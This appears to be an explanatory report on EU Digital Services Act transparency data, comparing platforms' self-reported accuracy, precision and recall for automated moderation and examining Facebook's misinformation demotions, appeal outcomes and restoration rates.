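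According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms had to use a common format from July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in that format, which cover the second half of 2025. The platforms calculated the accuracy and error rates in these reports themselves.

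| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's systems had an accuracy that rounded to 100% but missed almost half of what they should have caught. If YouTube's three figures all describe the same items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, and a system that flagged nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%. YouTube's figures are stranger than Facebook's, and it may have calculated recall in an unusual way.

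Accuracy figures can also change a great deal with the method. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, while the common format gives 91.8% for the next six months. A new definition seems a more likely explanation than a sudden fall in accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues found that only four of the eight platforms broke the figures down by language, although the rules require it.

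These numbers cover everything a platform prohibits, including nudity, spam and fraud, so they are not error rates for misinformation. An error here is any decision that departs from the platform's own rules, which can prohibit a true post or allow a false one.

In the first half of 2025, Facebook reduced the distribution of 8,982,386 posts in the EU as "Fact-Checked Misinformation", according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Automated systems handled 78% of these. Users complained about 207,579 decisions, and Facebook reversed 9,303.

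Only 4.5% of complaints about misinformation demotions succeeded, which reversed 0.1% of the demotions. For removed posts of all kinds, 35% of complaints succeeded. The lower rate for misinformation could mean that the decisions were good, or that users find it hard to overturn a fact-checker's verdict. Most people never complain, and nobody appeals when the system misses a false post.

The category's name suggests that people checked the claims first and software then found copies. Meta describes using this kind of matching technology for other violations. If it works the same way here, a lurid but true post would be unlikely to be flagged unless it resembled a claim already found false, and a reworded false post might be missed. The risks would then differ from those of a claim-only classifier, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

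Meta also reports how often it restored content that its automated systems had removed, which was 4.1% of the time for Facebook and Instagram combined. This rate excludes demotions, and therefore the nine million misinformation decisions. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Since even the lowest of these is above 4.1%, the combined figure must include a lot of other material that was restored less often.

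Dividing errors by all posts can make them look rare. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongly removed posts at under 0.1% of the hundreds of billions posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, but 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The number of wrongly removed posts then more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, across all kinds of content. We can't turn that into an error rate without knowing how many wrong decisions went unchallenged.

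None of the platform figures here separate emotional posts from calm ones, or emergencies from ordinary weeks. The closest are figures on monetization. In the same six months, Facebook's automated systems stopped 150,071 items in the EU from earning revenue because they concerned "Tragedy or Conflict". Creators disputed 10,257 of those decisions and won 30% of the disputes (3,033). Because the rule applies to subject matter regardless of accuracy, an accurate report from a disaster can lose its revenue even if no misinformation classifier flags it.
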